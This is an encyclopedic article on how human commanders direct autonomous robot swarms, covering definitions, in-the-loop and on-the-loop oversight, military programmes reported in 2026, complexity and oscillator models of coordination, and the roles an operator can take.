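# Human commanders and autonomous robot swarms as one system: roles, design, testing and limits

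## Swarms, command and control, and the human operator

A robot swarm is a group of robots that coordinate with one another, so a person can direct them as a group rather than one by one. Armed forces are the main buyers of swarms, and search and rescue is the most studied civilian use. In most designs, a human stays in charge of the group. Working out how one person or a small team can direct many machines at once involves robotics, psychology, military doctrine and law.

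In a hypothetical search for a walker missing in a wooded valley, a rescue service sends up twelve small drones directed by one operator. She draws the boundary of the search area on a screen, marks a power line to avoid and sets dusk as the deadline. The drones divide the valley among themselves. When one turns back with a low battery, its neighbours exchange messages and cover the strip it left. When a drone's camera detects a warm shape under the trees, the drone circles and sends the operator a picture. She judges whether the shape is the walker, a deer or a rock heated by the sun, then either sends a ground team or lets the search continue.

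She is the operator, a term for anyone who directs or supervises a swarm. If she also has the authority to change the mission's aim or call it off, she is its commander too. In a small rescue team one person may hold both roles, while in an army the operator often acts for a commander who is elsewhere. The operator, her screen and the software that sends orders to the twelve aircraft together form the command node.

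*Centralized Control Architecture for Mission-Critical Unmanned x Systems Swarms* (Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich, 2026) lists five components of a complete swarm: a command and control layer, a communication network, the individual vehicles, the algorithms that coordinate them, and the operator's interface. Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich, of the German Aerospace Center (DLR), stress that a failure in any one component can affect the whole system.

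### What counts as a swarm

Many drones flying at once are not necessarily a swarm. Each may have its own pilot, with the pilots coordinating among themselves, and this is still the usual arrangement. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that each drone in the American forces needs at least one trained operator, who steers it remotely through all but the most basic tasks. In March 2026 Russian military commentators described Ukrainian strikes with 300 to 400 drones on a narrow front, but The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, reprinted from The Economist, suggested only that swarms may have played a role.

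A drone light show can hold hundreds of aircraft in formation, but each flies a route that a designer wrote beforehand. The aircraft do not coordinate a new arrangement among themselves when conditions change.

Britain's Brimstone missile, which entered service more than twenty years ago, is a harder case. The missiles in a salvo follow a rule that spreads them over different targets. The article in The Straits Times treats such a rule as the simplest grade of swarming, but the coordination is very limited because the rule only prevents duplication. The search drones also share out new work when one of them drops out, and their operator can give the whole group a new task in mid-flight.

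Specialists also disagree about the definition. Researchers in swarm robotics, a field that grew in the early 2000s out of the study of insects and other social animals, usually require decentralised coordination. Each robot acts on what it senses nearby and on messages from its neighbours, without a central controller or a picture of the whole, and the group's behaviour emerges from these interactions. By that standard, the twelve drones would no longer be a swarm if a computer at the command node assigned each of them its strip of the valley.

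Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich define a swarm differently, as any coordinated group of three or more unmanned platforms that operates under unified command authority towards a shared objective. They accept every mechanism from central control to consensus among the machines. Read literally, this would include the light show too. The breadth of the definition matters to their argument because they recommend central control for missions in which failure would have serious consequences. They argue that an operator finds it difficult to understand and influence the emergent behaviour of many decentralised machines in real time. Their comparison rests on qualitative ratings drawn from the literature, not measurements. In those ratings, central control leads on predictability and ease of human integration but trails decentralised control on fault tolerance and robustness of communication.

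The British Army uses a looser definition. In a release from the defence ministry's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), Brigadier Kieran Sheldon of Army Headquarters described true swarms as "groups of robots that are commanded as collaborative groups". This definition emphasises the relation between commander and group and leaves open which computer does the coordinating. That emphasis is often more useful for understanding the human role, since the operator in the valley draws the same boundary whether the drones coordinate through a central computer or among themselves. If the radio link fails, however, drones that depend on a central computer receive no new assignments, while drones that coordinate locally can continue even though she can no longer direct them.

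Outsiders often cannot tell which definition a system meets. According to The Straits Times, the Israel Defense Forces used the first combat drone swarm in Gaza in 2021, but it remains unclear how the drones communicated with one another.

### Command, control and the loop

Military writers usually pair command with control and shorten the phrase "command and control" to C2. Command is setting a force's purpose and limits, and control is monitoring what the force does and correcting it. In the search, the boundary, the power line and the deadline belong to command. Control begins when the operator notices that two drones have covered the same slope and sends one across the stream. If twelve aircraft were piloted separately, most of the human effort would go into control. Swarm software handles much of that work, leaving the operator with command and the corrections the software does not make.

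Functions also differ in how much the software may do without the operator. Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich, following earlier work by Baum and Laux, call a system or function "human in the loop" if it cannot proceed without a decision from the operator. For example, no ground team sets out for the warm shape under the trees until she has judged the picture. A function is "human on the loop" if it proceeds by itself while a human supervises and can change what it does. For example, the drones divide the valley into strips and fly them without her approval, but she may redraw the strips.

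The same robot can have a human in the loop for one function and on the loop for another. In October 2026 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested a team of four ground robots at Fort Knox in Kentucky. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* quotes Jason Gregory, a technical adviser at the agency, as saying that all movement and detection were autonomous and that the robots did not fire until a human told them to. The firing was simulated. Humans were on the loop for movement and in the loop for firing, so a claim that a swarm "has a human in the loop" is incomplete unless it names the function.

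On-the-loop supervision also varies in timing. It is synchronous if the operator watches continuously and can step in at once. It is asynchronous if she reviews the system periodically or after it finishes a task, so that her corrections affect only what it does next. It is anticipatory if she sets constraints before the system begins to choose. This last kind is close to command in the sense above, because the boundary and the power line would keep shaping the search even if the operator's screen failed. But she could not then stop a drone that was making a mistake she had not foreseen. Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich therefore ask for a human on the loop for missions with grave consequences, ideally with synchronous supervision.

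### Why one operator, and why an operator at all

The first reason for giving one person many robots is that drones now require many people. Even the smallest drone can need up to six people to control and maintain it unless it follows a pre-programmed path, according to the article in The Straits Times. At that rate, the twelve search drones could need seventy-two people. Drones in a swarm still need maintenance, so the swarm would mainly reduce the number of pilots.

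The second reason is speed. Fink and Westlake (2026) argue that decisions take longer when people must manage every drone separately. Their article, *NATO Drones*, was written for the Center for European Policy Analysis, a Washington think tank, and both write as developers of swarm software with an interest in the conclusion. The third reason is coverage. Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich cite studies of search and rescue in which swarms covered more ground in less time than a single vehicle and coped better with the loss of one. That comparison supports using many drones, but it does not show that one operator with twelve drones does better than twelve pilots with one each.

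The first reason to keep a human operator is judgement. In an example much like the warm shape in the valley, Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich write that a rescue may depend on a person picking out a victim's exact position from a camera feed. The operator can also draw on information from outside the swarm. If the walker telephones home from the next village, no sensor over the valley will register it, and the twelve drones will keep searching until someone calls them back. For military missions, Fink and Westlake write that people must check, locate and update intelligence beforehand, because there may be little chance to correct it once communications fail, and because autonomy can speed up the consequences of a bad report. Where a swarm can use force, the law also gives reasons to keep a responsible person in charge.

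### Systems in use and on trial in 2026

Most public information about swarms controlled by a single operator comes from armed forces that want them and companies that sell them. In early 2026, TechRadar's *The Pentagon wants swarms of voice controlled AI drones* described true military swarming as largely unproven in combat.

The British Army has a test bed of eight uncrewed aircraft. Dstl reported in September 2026 that soldiers had completed eight weeks of experiments with it and would hold further trials in 2026 and 2027. Two industrial teams, one led by BlueBear, part of the Swedish group Saab, and the other by Applied Intuition, had supplied competing versions for the demonstrations. Dstl's release is an official first-hand account, so it is reasonably certain that the test bed exists and the trials took place. Dstl called the experiments successful but did not give performance figures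 or the number of operators.

Ukrainian units use swarming software on a small scale in the war. Sine Engineering, a company in Lviv, supplies a system called Pasika, with which drones find their own way to an area and circle there, in radio contact with one another, until the operator gives an instruction. Outside confirmation is scarce, though an article in The Straits Times reports that an operator in Ukraine's National Guard called Pasika highly effective. He is a serving soldier, not a neutral assessor, and his remark is not a measurement. Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich claim that keeping a human in the loop becomes virtually impossible under decentralised control. Pasika suggests that this is too strong, because its drones coordinate by radio and still wait for a person at one chosen step.

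A second Ukrainian company, Swarmer, reportedly had its first success in September 2025 with three aircraft under one operator, who used one of them to look for targets. Swarmer says it has since tested groups of up to 25. Fink and Westlake report that Swarmer's software has supported more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024, but they do not say how many of these involved a coordinated group. In March 2026, some Ukrainian analysts cited in the Straits Times article expected mature swarms of tens of drones to take another two or three years. The main obstacle is the mesh network, in which each drone relays data for the others, because it is difficult to extend to larger groups.

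In January 2026 the US Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, published a video from a programme called Swarm Forge. *Trzy cele zwalczone jednocześnie po raz pierwszy w historii* (2026), an article on the Polish technology site Chip.pl, reports that one soldier supervised three armed drones at once using Auterion's software. It describes him as a mission commander who gave general orders. The Straits Times describes a narrower role, in which the operator selects a target and the software does the rest. According to Chip.pl, each drone will also continue its task after losing contact with the operator. From then on, the operator can influence the drone only through what it received beforehand. Both articles rely on the department's video and on Auterion's chief executive.

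China has made the largest claim. On 25 March 2026 the state broadcaster CCTV showed a system called Atlas, in which one person is said to direct a group of drones. Its command vehicle can reportedly manage up to 96 aircraft from two launch vehicles. SlashGear's *China's New Drone Swarm System Allegedly Controls Over 90 Aircraft* notes that everything known about Atlas comes from state media and experts with ties to the state, and that nobody has verified it independently. The stated capacity of 96 is not evidence that one person can supervise that many aircraft well.

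The American programme closest to the idea of one commander for many robots is the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator. The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the US forces, launched it with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group on 13 January 2026 as a competition with up to 100 million dollars in awards (DIU 2026). The software turns a commander's intent, given by speech, text or touch, into instructions for machines. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, then the group's director, wanted people to state desired effects, constraints, timing and priorities in plain language. These are matters of command, and the software would work out most of the control. According to Breaking Defense, the intended user is an ordinary servicemember without special training. Donovan also asked that the human, "the ethical decision maker", always understand what the system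 is doing and why, but in the same statement he asked for greater speed, which leaves the operator less time to understand it.

Whether the orchestrator's vehicles count as a swarm depends on the definition. ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* explains that the orchestrator is meant to make vehicles work as one unit even though their makers never built them to cooperate. The DLR definition would cover such a group, but a strict requirement of decentralised coordination might exclude it.

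On 19 November 2026 the department announced that the programme had advanced. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) relays the announcement, which describes software that lets one operator command a mixed fleet but gives no number of vehicles or measure of performance. According to ExecutiveGov, evaluators tested the entries live and considered whether each one reduced the operator's workload and could integrate different kinds of vehicle. TechRadar had described the competition as lasting six months, but it was still running ten months after its launch. The department said it would publish the results when the competition ended.

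## Treating commander and swarm as one adaptive system

An engineer can study a swarm's operator, interface and robots together, or treat the operator as a controller who stands outside the machines and adjusts them. Writers who take the wider view use the term "hybrid system" for the command node and the swarm as a single complex adaptive system. The choice of approach affects what engineers test and where investigators look when a mission goes wrong.

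### Complex adaptive systems and emergence

A complex adaptive system, such as an ant colony or a financial market, consists of many parts that change their behaviour in response to one another and to their surroundings. *Command and Control in the Future* (Black, Lucas and colleagues, 2024), a RAND Europe study for the British defence ministry, found no agreed definition of complexity, but it usefully distinguishes complex systems from complicated ones. A complicated machine is hard to understand, but an expert can eventually work out and predict what it does. In a complex system, interactions between the parts produce behaviour that none of them has alone. The system is also adaptive if some of its parts, such as people or AI agents, adjust over time.

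Grisogono (2006), then a researcher at Australia's defence science organisation, sets a stricter test in *The Implications of Complex Adaptive Systems Theory for C2*. A system counts as adaptive only if it changes in ways that tend to increase its success. It must have a measure of success, a source of variation, feedback on each variation, and a way of keeping the variations that help. A system that only reacts does not qualify, because it does not learn from experience.

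The twelve drones searching the valley might fail this test. When one turns back, its neighbours cover its strip, but they follow the same rules all day. Their operator does learn, and after three false alarms from sun-warmed rocks, she tells the drones to ignore faint heat on south-facing slopes. The operator and drones together can therefore be adaptive in Grisogono's sense even if the drones alone are not.

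Emergent behaviour is group behaviour that arises from interactions among the robots and that no one programmed into any single robot. Grisogono distinguishes two uses of the word "emergent". A pattern may emerge over time, as when scattered drones settle into an even spacing. A property such as density may also emerge at a larger scale of description, since a swarm has a density and a single drone does not.

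### How complexity science shaped military swarming

Hälterlein's *The more-than-human biopolitics of swarming* (2025) traces these ideas into military planning through published, mostly American documents. Complexity science took shape as a field in the early 1980s. Its researchers held that simple local rules can produce ordered group behaviour, as when ants find a short route to food by following scent trails. In the 1990s, American officers began to describe war and their own organisations in the same terms. The US Marine Corps manual of 1996 presented command and control as a process of continuous adaptation. Major John Schmitt, who led its revision, argued that commanders should keep an organisation close to being out of control, because he thought it adapted best in that state.

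In 2000, John Arquilla and David Ronfeldt of the RAND Corporation proposed swarming as a doctrine for small networked units of soldiers. They borrowed from ants, bees and wolf packs but rejected complete self-organisation, because they thought someone had to keep "topsight", an overall grasp of the situation that no ant has. Military planners added robots as swarm robotics developed. In 2016 the Pentagon flew 103 small Perdix drones together and reported that the drones had made decisions collectively and rearranged themselves when some dropped out. Hälterlein advises against taking such military and company claims at face value.

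Hälterlein mainly argues that when engineers copied the adaptability of natural swarms, they also copied the unpredictability, because both come from the same interactions. A small local change can have a disproportionate effect on the group. A commander who intervenes too much suppresses the self-organisation that made the swarm attractive, and one who intervenes too little leaves harmful behaviour unchecked. Hälterlein concludes that the military thinking he studied has moved towards the idea of a "new hybrid" complex adaptive system made up of the swarm and its human commanders.

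### What "hybrid" adds

The parts of a hybrid system differ more than the ants in a colony do. Swarms normally complete their decision cycles orders of magnitude faster than people do, according to *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming*, a survey of the field by Hussein, Ghignone and colleagues (2018). The search also has twelve drones but only one operator. If a drone fails, the search loses a twelfth of its aircraft, but if the operator faints, it loses its only source of new aims.

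People can also reframe a problem. If the walker telephones home from the next village, the operator can set a new aim instead of covering the valley, while the drones can only rearrange their strips. Grisogono treats this as a difference in levels of adaptation. At the lowest level, a system adjusts its actions within its existing abilities, as the drones do when they share out a strip. At a higher level, it revises its own measure of success. At the highest level, co-adaptation, several adaptive systems redistribute roles, resources and authority among themselves.

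She also explains why revising the measure of success matters. Fast learning systems usually cannot wait for the real result, so they rely on a substitute that is quicker to observe. The drones might use the area they have photographed as a substitute for the chance of finding the walker. The substitute fails under dense trees, where a drone can photograph a hectare without seeing the ground. A person who notices this can correct the measure if the interface shows her what the drones are measuring.

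### Emergence and the observer

Vega and Nowzari (2025) argue in *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms* that whether a group shows emergence depends partly on who is observing it. They imagine six dots evenly spaced on a circle, all moving round it at the same speed. An observer who knows only the dots' positions can calculate their average speed and how closely their path fits a circle, and so establish that the group is circling, but cannot tell why.

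Vega and Nowzari give four mechanisms that could produce the motion:

- The dots are parts of one rigid object that rotates. There is only one thing, so nothing emerges.
- The dots are separate objects that an outside force carries round, and none reacts to the others. Vega and Nowzari call this nominal emergence.
- The dots are robots with a sensor that registers only whether another robot is in view. Each turns one way if it is and the other way if it is not. Under the right conditions a circle forms, although no robot's program mentions one. This is weak emergence.
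- Each robot runs a controller that keeps it circling a target and evenly spaced from its neighbours. The robots still react to one another, so Vega and Nowzari again speak of weak emergence, but they do not call the group a swarm because its designer built the circle into every robot.

An observer's verdict depends on scope (which parts she includes), resolution (how much detail she can see) and knowledge of the inner workings. Earlier work treated emergence as depending only on scope and resolution. Vega and Nowzari add knowledge because closer inspection might expose the rigid object but would not distinguish the other three cases, which have the same visible motion.

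A problem with defining emergence by surprise is that a behaviour stops being emergent as soon as somebody explains its mechanism, so the label reflects people's ignorance. Vega and Nowzari reply that a classification holds only relative to a stated body of knowledge. Defining emergence by what programmers wrote into the robots avoids some of this problem, because a robot's program doesn't depend on what the operator knows about it.

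Her knowledge still matters in practice. A map display shows her positions, like the six dots, and systems that look alike on it can respond very differently to a disturbance. If one robot drops out, a group on preset paths will carry on with a gap, while a reactive group may close the gap or break up. Engineers who have watched the reactive group in hundreds of simulations may expect this, but an operator on her first mission may take it for a malfunction. A report that a swarm "showed emergent behaviour" is therefore hard to use unless it includes who was surprised and what that person knew.

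### The joint human-swarm loop

The idea of studying person and machine together is older than robot swarms. Erik Hollnagel and David Woods set it out in *Joint Cognitive Systems* (2005), a founding text of cognitive systems engineering, which is a branch of human-factors research. Hasbach and Bennewitz summarise the approach in *A Neuro-inspired Theory of Joint Human-Swarm Interaction* (2020) as shifting attention from the exchange between operator and machine to how the two jointly accomplish a goal. In the valley search, an evaluator taking this approach would measure whether the operator and swarm found the walker in time, and would treat the operator's speed at the screen as one contributing cause.

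Hasbach and Bennewitz apply the approach to swarms under the name "joint human-swarm loop". They want such a loop to be adaptive, robust and scalable whatever its mission. Adaptivity means keeping critical variables within an acceptable range when something unexpected happens. Robustness means coping with demands the designers expected, such as the loss of a few robots. Scalability means that the number of robots can change during the mission. It is difficult to join a centralized operator to a distributed swarm without losing any of these properties. They assign most of the adaptivity to the human, who copes better with uncertainty, and expect the swarm's distributed structure to provide robustness and scalability.

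Hasbach and Bennewitz propose a design that treats the swarm as an extension of the operator's body. In animals, nerve circuits called central pattern generators produce rhythmic movements such as walking. Signals from the brain and feedback from the senses can speed up or alter the rhythm, but the brain does not direct every muscle. In the analogy, the operator provides the brain's signals, and the swarm acts as both the circuits and a sense organ. They give the example of a firefighter among robots. If the system detects that the firefighter is highly alert while nearby robots measure strong heat, part of the swarm switches to an evacuation warning without a deliberate order.

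The firefighter example also shows a weakness of the analogy for military use. If a commander's state of mind alters a swarm without any decision on her part, she influences the swarm but does not command it. That may be acceptable for a warning signal, but it would be a poor arrangement for a function that should wait for a human decision.

Hasbach and Bennewitz derive four predictions:

- Passive interaction will help, provided that the operator can understand it.
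- Signals should travel flexibly from robot to robot and carry as little information as possible.
- The operator should learn about the whole swarm through local exchanges that summarise distant information.
- Stimulating several of the operator's senses at matching times and places will help her to treat the swarm as part of her body.

In 2020 they left all four predictions to future empirical work. Their later article, *The design of self-organizing human–swarm intelligence*, includes a computational experiment in which the swarm serves as a self-organising interface with very simple logic. The experiment supports the feasibility of the predictions about signals within the swarm. The predictions about passive interaction and the senses concern human performance and experience, so only trials with people can test them.

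### Requisite variety

W. Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety, formulated in the 1950s, helps to explain why an operator might need the swarm's own responses. The law comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. Under this law, a regulator cannot reduce the number of different outcomes below the number of possible disturbances divided by the number of responses available to the regulator.

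The law holds when the regulator chooses one response for each disturbance and, under any single response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. The limit can be lower if the surroundings absorb some disturbances, so that two gusts of wind leave a drone in the same place under the same command. The law also describes the best case, in which the regulator recognises every disturbance correctly.

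As an example with invented numbers, suppose that 64 different disturbances can affect the search and the operator has 4 commands. However she assigns commands to disturbances, at least one command must serve 16 or more of them. Those disturbances produce different outcomes under that command, so at least 16 outcomes remain possible.

If the swarm can combine each of the operator's 4 commands with any of 8 local responses, such as climbing or closing a gap, the hybrid system has a repertoire of 32. Since 64 divided by 32 is 2, at least 2 outcomes remain. The improvement comes from the swarm's local responses, and occurs only if they suit the disturbances.

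The law concerns only the number of outcomes, not their quality, so all 16 outcomes in the first case might be acceptable and both outcomes in the second might be bad. Two is also only the minimum, and a badly designed swarm may never come close to it.

A swarm also creates disturbances. Hälterlein, drawing on a study by Andrew Ilachinski of the Center for Naval Analyses, writes that failures can arise from interactions among the robots, from operator input that has unforeseen effects, and from surroundings the designers did not anticipate. In the first case, two drones might each yield to the other and leave a slope unsearched.

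If the swarm's internal interactions can take 8 relevant forms, and each can coincide with any of the 64 outside disturbances and change the outcome, the hybrid system faces 512 disturbances. Its 32 responses then leave at least 16 outcomes, the same minimum as the operator had with 4 commands and no swarm responses. With 16 internal forms, the minimum rises to 32. Adding the swarm therefore lowers the minimum only if it multiplies the available responses by more than it multiplies the disturbances. Engineers would struggle to count the responses and disturbances for a real swarm because, as Hälterlein points out, nobody can know in advance all the group behaviours it may produce.

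### Decision cycles as coupled oscillators

Ashby's law concerns the number of responses, not their timing. The Australian defence scientist Alexander Kalloniatis has modelled timing by treating decision-makers as oscillators, which repeat a cycle. *Adversarial decision strategies in multiple network phased oscillators* (2020) justifies this by citing several established theories that describe human thought as a cycle. The best known in military circles is John Boyd's loop, in which a person observes, orients, decides and acts, then begins again.

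The mathematics comes from the physicist Yoshiki Kuramoto, who studied how oscillators synchronise. *Unifying warfighting functions in mathematical modelling* (2023) defines its terms for command and control. An angle represents how far a person has got through the current decision cycle. The natural frequency is how fast that person would decide if left alone, and the coupling strength is how strongly people respond to changes in one another's decision state. A network specifies who is linked to whom.

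In *Hybrid Human-Autonomous C2 systems*, Kalloniatis applied the model to the watch staff of a military headquarters and the information products they used. He tuned the coupling so that the simulated staff stayed in step during routine work. When he replaced the routine network of contacts with the more centralised one the staff used in a crisis, without changing the coupling, the simulated staff fell out of step with a probability of 13 per cent. The direction of this change agrees with an existing theory that centralised organisations cope less well with crises, but Kalloniatis called the validation crude because of the data available.

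He then added AI agents to the model, assuming that people decide slowly and in jumps while AI agents decide quickly and smoothly. An imbalance between the two could make the whole system unstable. In one set of runs, he imposed an outside rhythm on the agents. When the rhythm drove all of them, the people became disconnected from their information, but driving 45 per cent of them gave a good result. These runs simulated a headquarters, so they are only an analogy for a swarm.

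A model with one human and one swarm shows why speed matters. Treat the swarm's group decisions as one oscillator and the operator's decisions as another. Let θₕ and θₛ be their angles, ωₕ and ωₛ their natural frequencies, and K the coupling strength, equal in both directions. Kuramoto's equation, without noise or deliberate lags, then gives:

dθₕ/dt = ωₕ + K sin(θₛ − θₕ)

dθₛ/dt = ωₛ + K sin(θₕ − θₛ)

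Write φ for the gap θₛ − θₕ. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives:

dφ/dt = (ωₛ − ωₕ) − 2K sin φ

The two oscillators are locked when the phase gap φ between them stops changing, which requires sin φ = (ωₛ − ωₕ)/2K. Because a sine lies between −1 and 1, this is possible only if their natural frequencies differ by at most 2K, twice the coupling strength. Both oscillators then settle at the average of their natural frequencies. If the difference is larger, the faster oscillator keeps gaining on the slower one.

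Suppose the operator completes one decision cycle a minute and the swarm completes 60. The difference is 59 cycles a minute, so the coupling would have to be at least 29.5 cycles a minute. Even if an interface could achieve that, both would run at 30.5 cycles a minute, and the operator would have to make a decision about every two seconds. If only the swarm adjusted, the two could synchronize at the operator's pace, but the swarm would lose the speed people wanted it for.

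The calculation suggests linking the operator to slower decisions about the group, such as a change in the search boundary, and leaving the fast ones to the drones, rather than trying to match her to every decision the swarm makes. Grisogono's work also supports this division. She argues that an adaptive process must run much faster than the changes it has to cope with, so drones are suited to handling gusts and dropouts, and a person to handling changes that take many minutes or hours.

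An operator and a swarm can be well synchronised and still search the wrong valley. *Mathematical modelling of decision cycles in a competitive environment with neutral parties* (2022) identifies a related gap in early oscillator models, which treated the synchronisation of decisions separately from their purpose. Later versions link the decision cycles to a model of combat, so that the cycles affect an outcome.

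### Why the commander counts as a part

The argument for including the commander starts from the premise that the robots' behaviour depends on how the command node and the swarm are coupled. In the valley, a drone that finds a warm shape circles until the operator has judged its picture. If she takes ten seconds, the drone soon returns to its strip. If pictures pile up and she takes ten minutes, the drone uses up its battery and its neighbours spread out to cover its strip. They then fly higher and send poorer pictures, which take her longer to judge. With a different screen or a more experienced operator, the same twelve aircraft would search differently. Kalloniatis's headquarters model modestly supports the premise, since changing the network alone was enough to put the staff out of step.

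Nobody can fully design or judge the commander or the swarm alone when the property in question depends on the coupling between them. Other properties can be tested separately. A laboratory can measure a drone's battery life without an operator, and a psychologist can test an operator's eyesight without a drone, but neither measurement will establish whether the pair can finish the search by dusk.

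The commander is part of the system as well as its controller. Engineers have long analysed a thermostat and the room it heats as one closed loop in the same way. Taking part in the loop also changes the commander, unlike a thermostat. She learns which alarms to ignore, gets tired, and comes to rely on the swarm more or less than she did at the start. An analysis that treats her behaviour as fixed will miss these changes, which may matter more than any software setting on long missions.

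### Boundary, prediction and authority

A critic can object that the boundary of a system is a choice. Nothing in nature separates the operator and her drones from the headquarters that sent them, the programmer who wrote their rules or the weather. Grisogono accepts this, writing that real complex systems have no sharp boundary and that trying to include every interaction would mean including the whole universe. Vega and Nowzari also treat scope as something the observer sets, though they mention very large systems whose managing agents are necessarily part of what they manage.

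The objection means that the analyst chooses whether to count the commander as part of the system. Some choices are still better than others, because the boundary has to suit the question. An engineer improving a battery can leave the operator out. An investigator who wants to know why the search missed a slope should include her, because she and the drones influenced each other from minute to minute. The same investigator can treat a headquarters that intervened once, at noon, as an outside input. Black and colleagues draw a much wider boundary, describing command and control as a social and technical system of people, organisations and equipment, but they were advising a ministry on its future structure.

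Critics can also complain that the theory often gives commanders a metaphor when they need a prediction. For example, *Complex Adaptive Behavior of Hybrid Teams* (Canan, Sousa-Poza and Dean, 2017) represents each human-machine team member's understanding as an arrow in a Hilbert space, the geometrical setting of quantum theory. The axes stand for context, so one cue can mean different things to two members. Each judgement changes the arrow, so the order of judgements can affect the result. An operator who first decides whether a shape is moving may then be more or less likely to call it a person. To represent this effect, the usual formula for adding probabilities gains a term that is zero when order makes no difference. The distance between two arrows can also be used to measure disagreement.

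The mathematics is precise, but it is not clear exactly how it maps onto a real team. Canan and colleagues work through a two-agent example they describe as oversimplified, and they report no experiment. To use the formula, a team would first need a way to measure the arrows of an operator and a drone.

The popular phrase "edge of chaos" has a similar problem. Kalloniatis looked for signs of it in his own models and found that the headquarters network was too small and too structured to be truly chaotic. In models of conventional organisations with about 150 members, he found only a weak signal of a sudden change between disorder and order. Schmitt's advice to stay near the edge of being out of control therefore relies on a boundary that has not been measured.

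This objection is largely correct about the current theory, but it does not apply to the limits on outcomes and on locking. Those limits follow strictly from their assumptions, and an experimenter can check whether the assumptions hold for a given swarm. Grisogono adds that predictability comes in degrees. A forecast of the probability that the swarm will cover most of the valley by dusk may succeed even if a forecast of each drone's position an hour ahead fails.

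A commander and a swarm influence each other, but only the commander has authority. Black and colleagues quote the NATO definition of command as the authority vested in an individual of the armed forces to direct, coordinate and control military forces. A swarm can change what a commander believes by selecting the pictures she sees, and it may leave her few options by the time she looks. But it cannot order her to do anything, and no court can hold it responsible for the outcome. Hälterlein observes that the hybrid view has "reduced" the commander to a node in a network. That description fits the mutual influence but omits the legal relation between them.

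A description of who affects whom is compatible with a description of who has authority, but neither follows from the other. Knowing how the commander and swarm affect each other doesn't establish who may call off the search, whichever part of the system makes the routine decisions. Even if a designer made the swarm respond strongly to the commander and the commander respond weakly to the swarm, the commander's right to stop the mission would still be a rule people impose. Designers have to build that rule in separately, for instance as a recall command that every drone obeys whatever its neighbours are doing.

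## The commander's roles and where decisions are taken

A commander can exercise authority over a swarm only through the decisions its design leaves to her. Depending on the system, she may have to steer every aircraft or only set a boundary and a deadline before take-off. Designers must also choose which computers make the remaining decisions. That choice matters most when the radio link to the command node fails, because the swarm must then carry on, stop or change its plan without her.

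### Five roles in one search

Researchers have not agreed on a list of roles for the person who directs a swarm. *Human-Swarm Partnerships* (Steane, Oakes and colleagues, 2023), a review of 55 articles on the human side of swarms, cites a 2002 proposal of five roles. It also cites a later objection that operator, supervisor and peer have no strict boundaries because people move between them as their tasks change. Roles can also be sorted by what the operator decides and when, which again gives five. The operator could run the search for the missing walker in any of these five roles.

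As a direct controller, the operator decides every movement. She turns one drone left at the stream, then the next, and any drone she has not reached yet flies straight on or hovers. This works for a closer look at a single rock but not for twelve aircraft. *GURU* (2026), a paper on software agents for engineering and operations, points out that one person entering commands in sequence cannot keep choosing routes, preventing collisions and assigning objectives for a whole team.

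As an approver, she accepts or rejects each proposal before the swarm acts on it. The software proposes dividing the valley into twelve strips and waits for her approval, then does the same before it sends a drone across the stream. *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex scenarios* (2026) describes such a system, in which a language model breaks a mission into tasks. The operator checks the image-recognition labels on features of the surroundings, then the list of tasks, then which robots will do them. She can correct a label or drag a task from one robot to another. Once the robots start work, automated monitoring does much of the checking, and she becomes more of a supervisor.

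A live supervisor lets the drones make their own choices and intervenes when she sees a reason to. She might notice that they have left a sheltered gully until last and send them there sooner. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) summarises a comparison by Robinson and colleagues of human-robot teams with fully autonomous teams in realistic search and rescue. Operators helped when they redirected robots to cover the ground better or get through difficult terrain. Other interventions were unnecessary or made things worse, so a live supervisor also has to judge when to leave the swarm alone.

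A commander who sets goals and limits makes her decisions before launch. She chooses the boundary, the deadline and what a drone should do when it detects a warm shape. Scharre (2015), in *Commanding the Swarm*, describes several degrees of control. A commander may write a detailed plan that the swarm adapts as conditions change, or she may name only a task and leave the method to the swarm. She can also change the individual robots' preferences, for instance so that they favour footpaths over open slopes.

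As a teammate, she exchanges proposals with the software, and either can make the first one. The software suggests searching the stream bed first. She replies that the walker left his map in the car and probably stayed on the path, and the software offers a new plan with six drones along the path. *Warmth and Competence in the Swarm* (2026) went further and made people members of a simulated swarm. Each participant steered one robot while the other robots ran by themselves, and could broadcast the target's location to robots within radio range. Participants were teammates but not commanders, because they could influence the other robots but had no authority over them.

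| Role | What the operator decides | When | Place in the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct controller | Each movement | Before the movement | In the loop |
| Approver | Whether a proposed action goes ahead | Before the action | In the loop |
| Live supervisor | Whether to change what the swarm is doing | During the action | On the loop, synchronous |
| Setter of goals and limits | The aim and the limits | Before launch and between flights | In the loop for the aim; on the loop for what follows, anticipatory before launch and asynchronous in review |
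| Teammate | Which proposals to make, amend or accept | Throughout | Depends on what happens if she does not answer |

### Approval, veto and the timing of oversight

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) compares a human in the loop to a gate and a human on the loop to a switch. An analyst can tell which role the human has in a system by asking what would happen if that person did nothing.

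Two designs that look almost the same on a screen can differ by this test. In one, a drone requests approval to cross the stream and waits until the operator gives it. In the other, the drone will cross in ten seconds unless she objects. If she is busy with another picture, only the second drone crosses. Baum and Laux point out that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens's well-known 2000 scale of automation places approval and veto on neighbouring levels, as if they differed only in degree.

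An approval gate does little to ensure a good decision. An operator who approves every picture without looking at it is still in the loop, because nothing proceeds without her approval. Baum and Laux reserve the term "human overseer" for someone who is prepared to monitor a system and able to intervene, so as to reduce its risks substantially. By that standard, a good live supervisor provides more oversight than a careless approver.

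The live supervisor exercises synchronous oversight, one of the three kinds of timing for oversight on the loop. She does not have to watch all the time, as long as she can act before a decision takes effect. Suppose the software collects likely sightings all morning and sends them to the ground team at noon, except any she has struck out. Even if she looks at them only once, at half past eleven, her oversight is synchronous because she can stop each sighting from going out.

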